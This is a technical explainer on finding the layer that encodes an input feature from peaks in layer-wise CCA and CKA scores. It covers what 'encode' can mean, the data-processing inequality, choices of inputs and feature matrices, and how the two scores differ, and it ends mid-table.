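# Finding the layer that encodes an input feature from peaks in layer-wise CCA and CKA scores, and how to read a missing peak

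## What the method does and what "encodes" can mean

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer combines the previous layer's numbers using weights learned in training, then passes on a new list of numbers, called its activations. Each activation belongs to one unit of the layer. Nobody decides in advance what a unit halfway through the network will respond to, so to learn what a layer holds, researchers compare its activations with something they already understand.

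Researchers who want to know which layer of a neural network encodes a feature often choose one with a known formula. A short program can compute the edges in a photograph, the pitch of a note or the fractal dimension of a surface (a number for how its detail changes with the scale of measurement) without a neural network. The researcher then scores how closely each layer's activations match the feature, using canonical correlation analysis (CCA) or centered kernel alignment (CKA), and plots the scores against depth. Researchers often conclude that the highest-scoring layer encodes the feature, and some take a curve without a peak as proof that the network cannot encode it. Whether either conclusion is sound depends partly on statistics and partly on which of at least four different claims the researcher means by "encode".

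### The procedure

1. Choose a set of n inputs. A full description of a unit would list its response to every possible input, which is out of reach, so Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, define a unit by its responses over a finite dataset. Every later score describes the network on those inputs only.

2. Run the inputs through the network and record each layer's activations. With 50 images, as Raghu (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA*, explains, one unit gives 50 values. The values for all p units of a layer, side by side, form the activation matrix X, with n rows and p columns. Subtract from each column its own mean. The number of columns can be enormous: an early block of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, outputs 256 numbers at each of 28 × 28 positions, which makes 200,704 columns if the researcher keeps them all.

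3. Compute the feature on the same n inputs. The result is the feature matrix Y, again with one row per input and centred columns. Average loudness fills a single column, while a histogram of edge directions fills many.

4. Score each layer's X against the same Y. CCA finds the weighted sums of X's columns and of Y's columns that correlate most, and CKA compares the pattern of similarities among the examples in X with the pattern in Y. Both give a number between 0 and 1.

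5. Plot the score against depth and look for a peak, meaning a maximum that stands clear of the other layers and of the score that chance alone would give.

Nothing in these steps alters the network. The researcher only observes it, and this limits what the curve can support.

### How the method developed

Harold Hotelling published CCA in 1936. Raghu and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in 2017 by first discarding the directions in which a layer's activations barely vary. They mostly compared layers with other layers, but in one experiment they compared layers with single classes. Using a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they computed the CCA similarity between the layers and the logits, the network's raw output scores, for five classes. These were fire truck, husky, Eskimo dog and two breeds of terrier. The fire truck curve rose well before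 the dogs' curves. The husky and Eskimo dog curves were nearly the same, as were the two terrier curves.

The notes to the published code, Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks*, describe fire trucks as learned "much earlier in the network" than huskies. Raghu's blog post uses "faster", which is less precise because the plot shows depth in a trained network, not training time. The target was also an output, a logit, which is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. Its curve therefore has to climb towards 1 at the end, and only the depth at which it climbs is informative. The curve for a feature computed from the input need not climb towards 1.

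Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced CKA as a score for comparing layers in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, and used it to match up the layers of separately trained networks. In 2021, two groups used CKA or CCA to compare networks with input features. Yanchenko, Soltani and colleagues (2021), in *A Methodology for Exploring Deep Convolutional Features in Relation to Hand-Crafted Features*, used CKA to compare music classifiers with loudness, decay and wavelet measures, and noted that this extended CKA beyond its original purpose. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, compared the layers of wav2vec 2.0, a speech model trained on unlabelled audio, with spectrograms, phones (the individual sounds of speech) and words. They used CCA for the continuous features and mutual information for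 the phone and word labels.

In early 2024, El Zini, Musharrafieh and Awad made this practice an explicit rule in *On The Potential of The Fractal Geometry*. They look for peaks "to localize the layer that is responsible for the extraction of the feature", and write that the absence of peaks "suggests the inability of the network to encode the corresponding ...". They applied the rule to fractal dimension in four image classifiers, found low scores at every layer, and concluded that the networks cannot encode it. They use the cautious "suggests" in their methods section, but in the introduction they write that the same analysis will "prove" the point.

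### Four senses of "encode"

Suppose a toy network takes a single number m as input, its first layer passes m along unchanged, and the feature is m². The feature is then *present* in that layer, in the sense that the activations determine its value, since anyone who has m can square it.

A feature is *readable* if a simple map, usually a weighted sum, recovers it from the activations. In the toy network's first layer, m² is not readable. Over the inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the correlation between m and m² is zero because the contributions from positive and negative inputs cancel. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the biological example of signals leaving the retina, which carry the identity of the object in view but need much more processing by the brain before a linear decoder could recover it.

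A feature is *used* if the network's output depends on it. In *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, Su and Zhang (2026) give an example of a layer that holds a feature the network doesn't use. The layer holds two independent numbers, M and Z, and a classifier outputs only the sign of Z. A probe, which is a small model trained to predict a feature from a layer's activations, would recover M perfectly, even though changing M would never change the output.

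A feature is *learnable* if training could produce it. This is a claim about an architecture and a training method, so measurements on one set of weights are only indirect evidence about it. Pasad and colleagues compared wav2vec 2.0 with published versions of it that had been fine-tuned (trained further) to transcribe speech. In the larger model, the top six of 24 layers carried more information about word identity after fine-tuning than before. The lower values before fine-tuning reflected the original training task, not a limit of the architecture.

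Most of these senses do not imply one another. A feature must be present to be readable, and at least partly present to be used, but a later layer may use a feature in a form that no weighted sum can recover. Su and Zhang give formal definitions. In their terms, a layer encodes M if the mutual information between the two exceeds some threshold. This is laxer than presence as defined here, since a layer that half-determines M would qualify. M is decodable if some readout from a stated family predicts it with less than a stated error, so a claim of decodability is incomplete unless it names the family. M is used if intervening to change its value changes the distribution of outputs.

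CCA and linear CKA concern readability, since both depend on linear relations between X and Y, though they weight those relations differently. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish decoding from computation using the example of a chatbot that refuses some requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may hold another concept that drives both the activations and the refusal.

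### Why a rising curve is not new information

The input fully determines any feature computed from it, so the network starts with all the information about that feature, in some form, and has no other source for it. Each layer can then keep that information, lose some of it or change its format.

Information theory makes this exact. The mutual information I(Y; H) measures how much knowing H reduces uncertainty about Y. Let H₁ be the activations of one layer, H₂ those of the next, and Y the feature. Because H₂ is a function of H₁, it adds nothing for someone who already has H₁, so I(Y; H₂ | H₁) = 0. Splitting the information that the two layers jointly hold about Y in both possible orders then gives

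I(Y; H₁) = I(Y; H₂) + I(Y; H₁ | H₂).

The last term cannot be negative, so I(Y; H₂) ≤ I(Y; H₁). This is the data-processing inequality. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) gives a proof of the same kind for information about which features belong to which object.

Alain and Bengio (2016) state the consequence in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* as "New information is never added". Their measurements on ResNet-50 seem to contradict this, since linear probes trained to name the object in a photograph were wrong 94% of the time after the first block and 31% of the time after the last. They explain the improvement by saying that the network distils information into a form that is convenient to compute with. As an example, they show a picture of a lion beside a hexadecimal dump of the same picture, which holds the same information but which a person could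 not decode in time to run away.

Two more layers in the toy network reproduce the effect. In layer 2, unit A outputs m when m is positive and 0 otherwise, while unit B outputs −m when m is negative and 0 otherwise. Layer 3 computes A − B.

| Input m | Layer 1 | Layer 2, unit A | Layer 2, unit B | Layer 3 | Feature m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
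| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

At layer 1 the CCA score is 0. At layer 2 the weighted sum A + B gives 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, which correlates with m² at 0.96. At layer 3 the score is 0 again. Linear CKA goes from 0 to 0.25 and back to 0. Both scores peak at layer 2, but all three layers hold the same information, since m can be worked out from any of them.

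Such a curve is closer to a measure of usable information, which *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines as the gain in predicting Y using only a restricted set of models. If the set contains every possible model, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear predictors with fixed Gaussian noise, usable information is proportional to the share of variance that a linear regression explains. Computation can create usable information. The paper's example is an encrypted message, which in principle holds everything the plain text does but is nearly useless to a reader until someone decrypts it.

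By the data-processing inequality, no layer can hold more information about a label than the raw input does, and some researchers concluded that probing is therefore pointless. Hewitt and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply that the goal was never to estimate mutual information, and that the form in which a layer holds a feature is worth studying. That seems right, and it also applies to CCA and CKA curves, so a researcher has to describe the result as a change in the feature's form.

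The inequality applies to a whole layer through which all the information passes, but part of a layer can gain information. Pasad and colleagues note this about their own measurements, which they took from short stretches of audio. Attention lets each position draw on the entire utterance, so the activations for one word may come to contain information about neighbouring words. In a network with shortcut connections, a side branch can also contain less information than a later layer, because the shortcut carries the rest around the branch.

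Networks differ in how much information about the input they lose from layer to layer. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that standard decoder-only language models, the usual design for chatbots, almost surely map different prompts to different internal states, and they recovered the exact text from the activations of a layer. Every feature of the prompt is therefore present at every layer of such a model, so presence alone can't single out one layer. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and does not carry over to the usual image classifiers, which also discard detail by pooling neighbouring positions. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reviews reconstructions of images from their activations, which keep photographic detail in shallow layers and progressively less of it in deeper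 ones. A falling curve in an image network may therefore reflect real loss or only a format that the score handles badly, and we can't tell which from the curve alone.

### The two inferences

The first inference is that the layer where the score peaks is responsible for extracting the feature. A genuine peak shows that the feature is most readable at that layer, by the chosen score and on the chosen inputs. Calling the layer responsible also implies that it made the feature readable and, on a natural reading, that the rest of the network relies on the result. In the toy network, layer 2 does make m² readable, but layer 3 uses only the difference A − B, not the sum that matches the feature. Adding the same amount to both units would therefore leave the output unchanged. A close match can also occur without training. Yanchenko and colleagues found that the last convolutional layer of their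 music networks resembled the hand-computed features more closely before training than after.

The second inference, from a missing peak to an incapable network, needs more evidence than the first. A low, flat curve shows at most that one score did not detect the feature in one sample. Su and Zhang list three explanations for a probe that finds nothing: the layer may not hold the signal, the probe may be too simple to detect it, or the experiment may have too few examples to reveal an effect of that size. Even proof that the feature is absent would apply only to one set of trained weights. El Zini and colleagues asked whether networks encode fractal geometry "without explicit training", which is a question about what networks learn incidentally from training on other tasks. The claim that networks cannot encode it is about learnability, and supporting that claim would require training a network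 to produce the feature and seeing it fail.

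## Choosing the inputs, the activations and the feature matrix

Before computing any score, the researcher has to pick the inputs, turn each layer's activations into the matrix X, and write the feature as the matrix Y. Each choice can create, move or flatten a peak, so a score curve can be low because of the data rather than the network.

### Inputs on which the feature varies

If every recording in the sample has the same pitch, the centred pitch column contains only zeros, and CCA and CKA are both undefined. Too little variation is harder to notice. Suppose one unit outputs the pitch plus unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1. If pitch has a standard deviation of 3 across the recordings, the correlation between the unit and pitch is 3/√(3² + 1²) = 0.95. If pitch has a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.45, although the network is the same. A histogram of the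 feature shows the problem, and adding inputs with extreme values of the feature fixes it.

The scale of the inputs can also change CKA scores. *MOSAIC* (Chanda and Madiraju, 2026) compared pretrained networks for analysing tissue images with one another. On one collection of slides, the average linear CKA between networks fell from 0.56 at 5× magnification to 0.50 at 20×, while a variant of CCA barely changed.

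### Features that vary together

A layer can score well on a feature it does not carry if that feature correlates with one it does carry. Suppose the singers in a set of recordings sing high notes louder, so that pitch and loudness correlate at 0.8. A layer that carries only loudness then has a CCA score of 0.8 for pitch. If the other layers carry neither feature, the pitch curve has a clear peak at that layer.

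To check for this, the researcher computes the correlation between the feature and every other feature the network is likely to encode, on the same inputs. When the features have several columns, the researcher can instead compute CCA between the two feature matrices, without involving the network. Scatter plots also help, because two features with a curved relation can have a correlation near zero.

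If two features do correlate, linear regression can remove one from the other. Let L be the centred matrix of the unwanted feature, here loudness. Then

Y′ = Y − L(LᵀL)⁻¹LᵀY

is the part of Y that L does not predict. The loudness-only layer now scores 0 for pitch. A layer that carries only pitch also drops, from 1 to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, because its activations still include the part of pitch that tracks loudness. Applying the same formula to X removes that part and brings the score back to 1. This two-sided version is called partialling out, and it is usually the one to use.

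The regression removes only linear dependence, so removing a curved relation requires extra columns in L, such as squared terms. When two features correlate at 0.95, the regression leaves less than a tenth of the variance of Y, and much of that may be measurement error. In that case it is better to change the inputs, for example by synthesising every pitch at every loudness.

CKA has a related problem. It compares patterns of similarity among examples, and images with similar pixels tend to have similar activations in early layers whatever the network has learned. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two random networks by adding heavy noise to the weights of a trained image classifier. On 20 images, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99, while those of the trained classifier and a version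 fine-tuned on similar images had a CKA of 0.95. To correct for pixel similarity, the paper subtracts αK⁰ from K, where K is a layer's n × n similarity matrix, K⁰ is the matrix for the raw pixels, and α is chosen by regression to make the remainder as small as possible. It then drops the negative eigenvalues so that CKA can use the result. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair scored 0.72.

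Cui and colleagues used this correction to compare networks with each other. When a network is compared with a feature computed from pixels, the same correction could remove the feature itself. For example, average brightness may account for much of the pixel similarity between photographs. Building K⁰ from the specific competing feature seems safer.

### Turning a layer into a matrix

A convolutional layer outputs a grid of positions, with one number per channel at each position. The researcher can flatten the grid, which gives one column for every channel at every position, or average each channel over all positions, which gives one column per channel.

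Averaging over positions removes any feature that depends on location. The table shows a layer with one channel and two positions, which responds to a bright spot on the left or right of an image.

| Image | Left position | Right position | Average | Side (left = 1, right = −1) | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
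| D | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

When the two positions are flattened into two columns, the difference between left and right tracks the side well, with a CCA score of 0.95 and a linear CKA score of 0.90. After averaging, both scores are 0. For brightness, CCA gives 1 either way, but linear CKA rises from 0.10 on the flattened layer to 1 on the averaged one, because most of the variance in the flattened columns concerns the side. A researcher who flattens could therefore miss brightness in a CKA curve, while averaging could hide the side in either curve.

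Flattening has its own drawback for CCA, because very wide matrices raise the score regardless of the feature, as *The Curse of Low Task Diversity* (2022) warns. El Zini and colleagues flattened the activations by concatenating the outputs of all the neurons in a layer.

A third option is to treat each position as a separate example. Raghu and colleagues recommend this for comparing two versions of the same layer, whose positions correspond, and flattening for comparing layers at different depths. Positions can also serve as rows for a hand-computed feature that has a value at each one, such as an edge map shrunk to the layer's grid. A thousand images would give 784,000 rows at a layer with 28 × 28 positions, though rows from the same image are far from independent.

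Some studies arrange the feature matrix differently for different scores. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) flattened activations for linear CKA but used positions as rows for PWCCA, a variant of CCA that weights the correlations by importance. When two scores computed this way disagree, the difference between the matrices may be the reason.

In a transformer, each position is a token, which is a piece of text or a patch of an image. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that averaging a language model's activations over the tokens it generated gave a higher CKA with an image model than any single token's activations did.

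### Resolution, span length and centring

Row i of X and row i of Y must describe the same stretch of the input. Speech networks typically output one vector every 20 milliseconds, while a standard spectrogram has one every 10, so pairing row 50 with row 50 would compare different moments. This mismatch would lower the scores of fast-changing features more than those of slow ones, and could make the network appear to encode slow features better. Averaging or downsampling the finer matrix until both have the same step and window length fixes this.

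Span length is another confound when activations are averaged over spans. Averaging n positions reduces independent noise by a factor of √n, so long spans give steadier vectors than short ones. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, examined the claim that code models represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. Across 164 programming problems and four models, the ratio of text lengths alone explained 52% to 75% of the variance in apparent closeness to Python, measured by the cosine similarity between averaged activations. This similarity depends on a direction that all the vectors share. Centring removes that direction, but vectors from short spans still scatter more widely, so span length is one of the features to check.

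In one of the models, length and two other predictors explained 72% of the variance with cosine similarity and 13% with linear CKA. Mitra and Kumar attribute the drop to CKA, but they also stopped averaging when they switched to it, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

Centring should come after any pooling, and skipping it can produce a high score for uncorrelated data. Suppose a unit outputs 9, 10 and 11 on three inputs, and a feature has values 11, 8 and 11. Their correlation and their linear CKA after centring are both 0. Without centring, the same CKA formula gives 0.97, because all the numbers are large and positive. Mitra and Kumar also tried the RV coefficient, an older statistic that equals linear CKA when the columns are centred. Longer relative length raised the RV coefficient and lowered CKA, so the two calculations must have differed in centring or some other step.

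### Building the feature matrix

With a single-column feature, the CCA score is the highest correlation between the feature and any weighted sum of the layer's units. With several columns, researchers usually average several correlations. If a layer encodes one of ten unrelated columns perfectly and the other nine not at all, it scores 0.1, which is easy to mistake for a missing peak. Plotting the columns separately before combining them helps avoid this mistake.

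Nguyen, Fredouille and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Pathological Speech Assessment Model Know about Acoustic Features?*, scored every layer of a speech network against each of 25 acoustic measurements. They averaged the scores within three groups instead of computing one joint score per group, because the groups had 2, 18 and 5 members and joint scores would not have been comparable. At the last layer, the spectral group averaged 0.77, pitch and loudness 0.71, and voice quality 0.65. These averages hide wide variation within the spectral group, which contains both the measurement with the highest correlation across layers and the one with the lowest.

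The columns of the feature matrix should also describe only one feature. In *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?*, Pasad, Chien and colleagues (2024) avoided learned word vectors because these mix grammar with meaning. They instead used separate matrices for part-of-speech frequencies and meaning categories.

Labels need coding. Numbering the phones of English from 1 to 39 would imply that phone 2 lies between phones 1 and 3. One-hot coding avoids this by giving each label its own column, with a 1 for examples that have the label and a 0 for the rest. It has three side effects:

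- The centred columns add up to zero in every row, so one of them is redundant and the matrix inversion in CCA fails. The researcher can drop a column or add a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix.
- The first CCA correlation is high almost regardless of the layer. The weights on Y can pick out a single label, so the layer only has to separate that label from all the others. Pasad (2025), in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, found this correlation high at every layer for phones and words, and advises against using it alone.
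- Common labels count for more in linear CKA. A label on half the examples has a column variance of 0.25, and a label on 1% of them has 0.0099, about 25 times less. Sampling every label equally often removes the difference.

Units cause the same problem in CKA. If pitch in hertz has a standard deviation of 100 and loudness on a scale from 0 to 1 has a standard deviation of 0.2, the score depends almost entirely on pitch. Dividing each column of Y by its standard deviation fixes this. CCA is unaffected by such scaling. Rescaling the columns of X, however, would discard some information about the relative size of directions within a layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* argues that this information is meaningful because networks trained from different starting weights develop similar large directions.

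Equal variances do not stop a block of similar columns from taking over. Linear CKA is

‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared dot products of all pairs of columns, so nine copies of a column count nine times. Let Y contain nine identical columns for edge strength and one unrelated column for colour. A layer whose only unit tracks edge strength scores 9/√82 = 0.99, and a layer whose only unit tracks colour scores 1/√82 = 0.11. With a single edge column, both would score 0.71. Real features often have such blocks, for example the same measurement at nine neighbouring scales. Dividing the nine columns by √9 restores the balance, as does scoring the two features separately. CCA gives both layers a 1 in every version, provided the researcher drops the duplicates before inverting.

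### A worked design from speech

Pasad's thesis applies the procedure to pretrained speech networks at three time scales. The inputs come from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and an alignment program marks where each phone and word begins and ends. Each network processes a whole utterance, and Pasad then extracts the activations for each span.

| Span | Rows | Feature matrix Y | How the rows of X are made |
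|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | about 180,000, from 500 utterances | 80 filter-bank values | no pooling over a segment; step and window matched to Y |
| Phone | about 7,000 | 39 one-hot columns | mean of the middle third |
| Word | about 7,000 | 500 one-hot columns | mean of all frames |

Filter-bank values measure the energy in 80 frequency bands over 25 milliseconds. One frame of the network covers about the same length of time, so frames need no further pooling. Pasad takes a moving average of a layer's activations if the layer has a finer time step than the filter bank, and downsamples the filter bank if the layer has a coarser one.

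The thesis discards the first and last thirds of each phone because frames near a boundary mix two phones. This mixing comes from co-articulation, in which speakers begin to shape the next sound before they finish the current one.

A word's identity depends on its whole sequence of sounds, so the average covers every frame. Averaging ignores order, and if each frame held only its own sound, "pat" and "tap" would have nearly the same average. Attention lessens this problem by letting each frame carry information about its surroundings. Pasad also tried single frames and quarters of a word, and averages over the second or third quarter correlated with word identity as strongly as the whole-word average, so the whole word is a safe choice but not the only workable one. Pasad and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a score may fall in deeper layers because information about the word has moved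 to frames outside it.

The samples are roughly balanced across labels, with about 180 examples per phone but only 14 per word. The phone and word curves therefore have different chance levels, so their heights are not directly comparable.

Other groups have pooled differently. *Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models on Children's Speech and Infant Vocalizations* (2024) kept the middle third and used about 600 examples per phone. *An Empirical Analysis of Speech Self-Supervised Learning at Multiple Resolutions* (2024) averaged over the whole span for both phones and words, so its phone scores include the boundary frames that Pasad left out.

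CCA scores are less exposed to overfitting when they are computed on rows that weren't used to fit the weights. In 2021 the team fitted the weights and computed the scores on the same rows. In *Comparative Layer-wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) fitted the weights on 80% of each sample, tuned on 10% and scored the remaining 10%. The trends stayed similar.

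### What to state

For someone else to reproduce the curve, the researcher has to give:

- the dataset, the number of rows, the rule for selecting them and the number per label
- the feature's mean and spread, and its correlation with other likely features
- anything regressed out, and whether from X, Y or both
- the exact point in each layer where the recording took place, and the array's shape before and after pooling
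- the span, time step or grid size of each row, and the method of aligning X with Y
- the formula or code for the feature, with its settings, number of columns and label coding
- the centring, scaling and any dropped columns or added constants
- the rows used for fitting and for scoring, and the number of repeat samples

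## Choosing the score: CCA, CKA and what each can detect

Even with X and Y fixed, the choice of score can decide whether the curve has a peak. At the second layer of the toy network, CCA gave 0.96 for m² and linear CKA gave 0.25 from the same activations. The scores differ because CCA measures how well the layer predicts the feature, while linear CKA depends on how much of the layer's variation the feature accounts for. A layer can predict a feature perfectly even if that feature accounts for almost none of the layer's variation.

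### CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

CCA looks first for the two weighted sums, Xa and Yb, that correlate most:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xa, Yb), over all weights a and b.

It then finds another pair of sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until one matrix runs out of columns. This gives c canonical correlations, where c is the number of columns in the narrower matrix (assuming no column is redundant). The usual score is their mean,

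CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_c) / c,

though some researchers average the squares instead.

The canonical correlations can be computed in one step as the singular values of Q_YᵀQ_X. Here Q_X is a matrix whose columns are uncorrelated, have length 1 and can be combined to give every column of X, and Q_Y is the same for Y. Replacing X with Q_X makes every direction in the layer (a weighted sum of units) count equally, however little the activations vary along it.

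That is a drawback if the small directions contain mostly noise. SVCCA removes them before running CCA. It keeps only the layer's highest-variance principal components, just enough to reach a set share of the total variance, usually 99%, and does the same for Y.

PWCCA keeps every direction but weights the correlations. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, compared layers during training with the same layers at the end. Many of the canonical correlations were still changing after the network's performance had settled, which suggested that those directions were noise and that a plain mean would understate the similarity. Their score is

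PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|,

where hᵢ is the i-th canonical sum of X, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the j-th column of X. A correlation counts for more if its direction accounts for more of the original columns.

The weights can also come from Y, and according to Pasad the original code takes them from whichever matrix is narrower. If Y is a hand-computed feature, it is usually the narrower one. PWCCA then gives more weight to high-variance columns of Y, rather than to high-variance directions of the layer. Suppose Y has two uncorrelated columns, and the layer encodes one perfectly and the other not at all. Mean CCA is 0.5. PWCCA is 0.9 if the units of measurement give the encoded column nine times the standard deviation of the other, and 0.1 if the ratio is reversed. Standardising the columns of Y prevents this. If Y has only one column, PWCCA equals CCA because there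 is only one correlation to weight.

### Linear and RBF CKA

CKA starts from the similarities between examples. In linear CKA, the similarity of two examples is the dot product of their rows, so the layer gives an n × n table XXᵀ and the feature gives YYᵀ. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each read as one long list of numbers. This is equivalent to the formula used earlier,

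linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

RBF CKA uses a different similarity. If d is the distance between the activations for two examples, their similarity is exp(−d²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With K as the layer's table of similarities and L as the feature's, the score is

CKA = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) tr(LHLH)),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries and H is the matrix that subtracts means. Using dot products for K and L gives linear CKA again.

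The bandwidth σ determines how close two examples must be to count as similar. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* sets σ to a fraction of the median distance between examples and reports that RBF and linear CKA gave similar results in most experiments. The mathematical reason is that RBF CKA approaches linear CKA as σ grows, a theorem cited by Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025) in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*.

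The bandwidth σ matters most for curved relations. Suppose a layer has one unit x that follows a normal distribution, the feature is x² with a linear kernel, and the sample is large. Linear CKA is then 0, while RBF CKA is 0.36 when σ equals the median distance between examples and 0.06 when σ is five times that. If σ is very small, each example resembles only itself, and every one-column feature gets the same score, 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of examples. An RBF curve is therefore hard to interpret without its bandwidth, and it helps to plot curves for several bandwidths.

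### Changes that leave each score the same

CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear change to a layer, such as multiplying one unit's output by 1,000 or replacing two units with their sum and difference. The argument for this invariance is that the next layer could cancel the change by adjusting its weights, so the network would produce the same output.

Linear CKA is invariant only to rotating the layer (including reflecting it or reordering its units) and to multiplying the whole layer by one number. RBF CKA has the same invariances if σ is set in proportion to the median distance between examples. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* defends this narrower invariance by arguing that training by gradient descent depends on how much the data varies along each direction. In a linear model, gradient descent makes progress first along the directions in which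 the inputs vary most.

SVCCA is invariant to an invertible linear change only if its SVD step keeps the same directions before and after the change. The paper lists PWCCA as invariant to neither invertible linear changes nor rotations, but this applies to changes in the matrix that supplies the weights. If Y supplies them, an invertible linear change to the layer leaves PWCCA the same.

CCA is suited to testing whether a weighted sum can recover a feature, because rescaling doesn't affect its score and a weighted sum can undo any rescaling. But CCA gives every feature a perfect score once the layer has as many independent columns as there are examples.

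### A feature with one column

The difference between the scores is easiest to see when the feature is a single column y, centred and scaled to length 1. The layer's i-th principal component has variance λᵢ, and uᵢ is the vector of its values on the n examples, also scaled to length 1. Then uᵢ · y is the correlation between that component and the feature.

The weighted sum that correlates best with y is the one that linear regression finds. The components are uncorrelated, so their squared correlations with y add up:

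CCA = R = √(Σ (uᵢ · y)²).

R is the multiple correlation, and R² is the share of the feature's variance that the layer explains. The variances λᵢ do not appear.

In linear CKA, ‖YᵀX‖² becomes Σ λᵢ(uᵢ · y)², ‖XᵀX‖ becomes √(Σ λᵢ²), and ‖YᵀY‖ is 1, apart from factors of n − 1 that cancel. So

linear CKA = Σ λᵢ(uᵢ · y)² / √(Σ λᵢ²).

Linear CKA weights each component by its variance. In the toy network's second layer, the components are A − B and A + B, with variances in the ratio 5 to 1.4. Only A + B correlates with m² (correlation 0.96), so linear CKA is 1.4 × 0.96² / √(5² + 1.4²) = 0.25.

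The table applies the formulas to two larger layers. It includes Procrustes similarity, which measures how closely a rotation can match one matrix to the other after both are scaled to the same overall size. For a one-column feature, it equals √(Σ λᵢ(uᵢ · y)² / Σ λᵢ).

| Layer | Feature | CCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction of variance 100, nine of variance 1 | Lies exactly on the large direction | 1 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
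| Same layer | Lies exactly on a small direction | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Same layer | Correlates at 0.3 with the large direction and at 0 with the rest | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 100 directions of equal variance | Lies exactly on one direction | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the first layer, linear CKA ranks a feature that the layer barely predicts above one that it predicts perfectly. SVCCA's score for the feature in the small direction depends on the variance threshold. At 90%, SVCCA keeps only the large direction, so the score is 0. At 99%, it keeps nine of the ten directions, usually including the feature's.

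In the layer with equal variances, linear CKA is only 0.1 even for a perfectly readable feature, because the other 99 directions add to the denominator but not to the numerator. With d directions of equal variance, the score is R²/√d, whichever direction the feature lies on.

In this formula, no single λᵢ can exceed √(Σ λᵢ²), so linear CKA can't exceed R². A linear CKA of 0.6 for a one-column feature means the layer explains at least 60% of the feature's variance in that sample. With a linear CKA of 0.01, the layer could explain anywhere from 1% to 100% of it. So for a single column, a high CKA score is good evidence that the feature can be read from the layer, but a low score is very weak evidence that it can't.

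Another way to write the score separates two causes of a low value:

linear CKA = V × √PR.

V is the share of the layer's variance that the feature explains. PR is the participation ratio, (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ², which is 1 when a single direction has all the variance and d when d directions share it equally. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) describes the ratio as a measure of effective dimensionality.

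Because V and PR both vary with depth, a CKA curve can rise or fall even when readability stays constant. Suppose a feature is perfectly readable in three successive layers, which have 4, 25 and 100 directions of equal variance. CCA is 1 in all three, while linear CKA falls from 0.5 to 0.2 to 0.1.

### Small directions in trained networks

These examples matter in practice because a trained network can put important features on small directions. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute two features of a list of binary inputs, one a simple linear function and the other highly nonlinear. It computed both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. PR is the same for both features because they are in the same layer, so by the formula above,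 the easy feature's linear CKA must be at least about ten times the hard one's. The final layer still computes both features from weighted sums of that layer's activations.

The order of learning explains part of this gap. Features that the network learns earlier tend to take up more variance, and the gap narrowed when training started with the hard feature. In the earlier experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a feature's prevalence in the data also affected its share of the variance. A low CKA score may therefore mean only that a feature was rare, complex or learned late.

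Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested several scores for this weakness. They took the last layer of BERT, a language model, and deleted its principal components, starting with the smallest. They compared each reduced layer with the original and counted the change as detected once the measured difference exceeded that between two networks trained from different random starting weights. They also trained a linear probe to classify the sentiment of sentences, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

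| Score | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point, from 80% |
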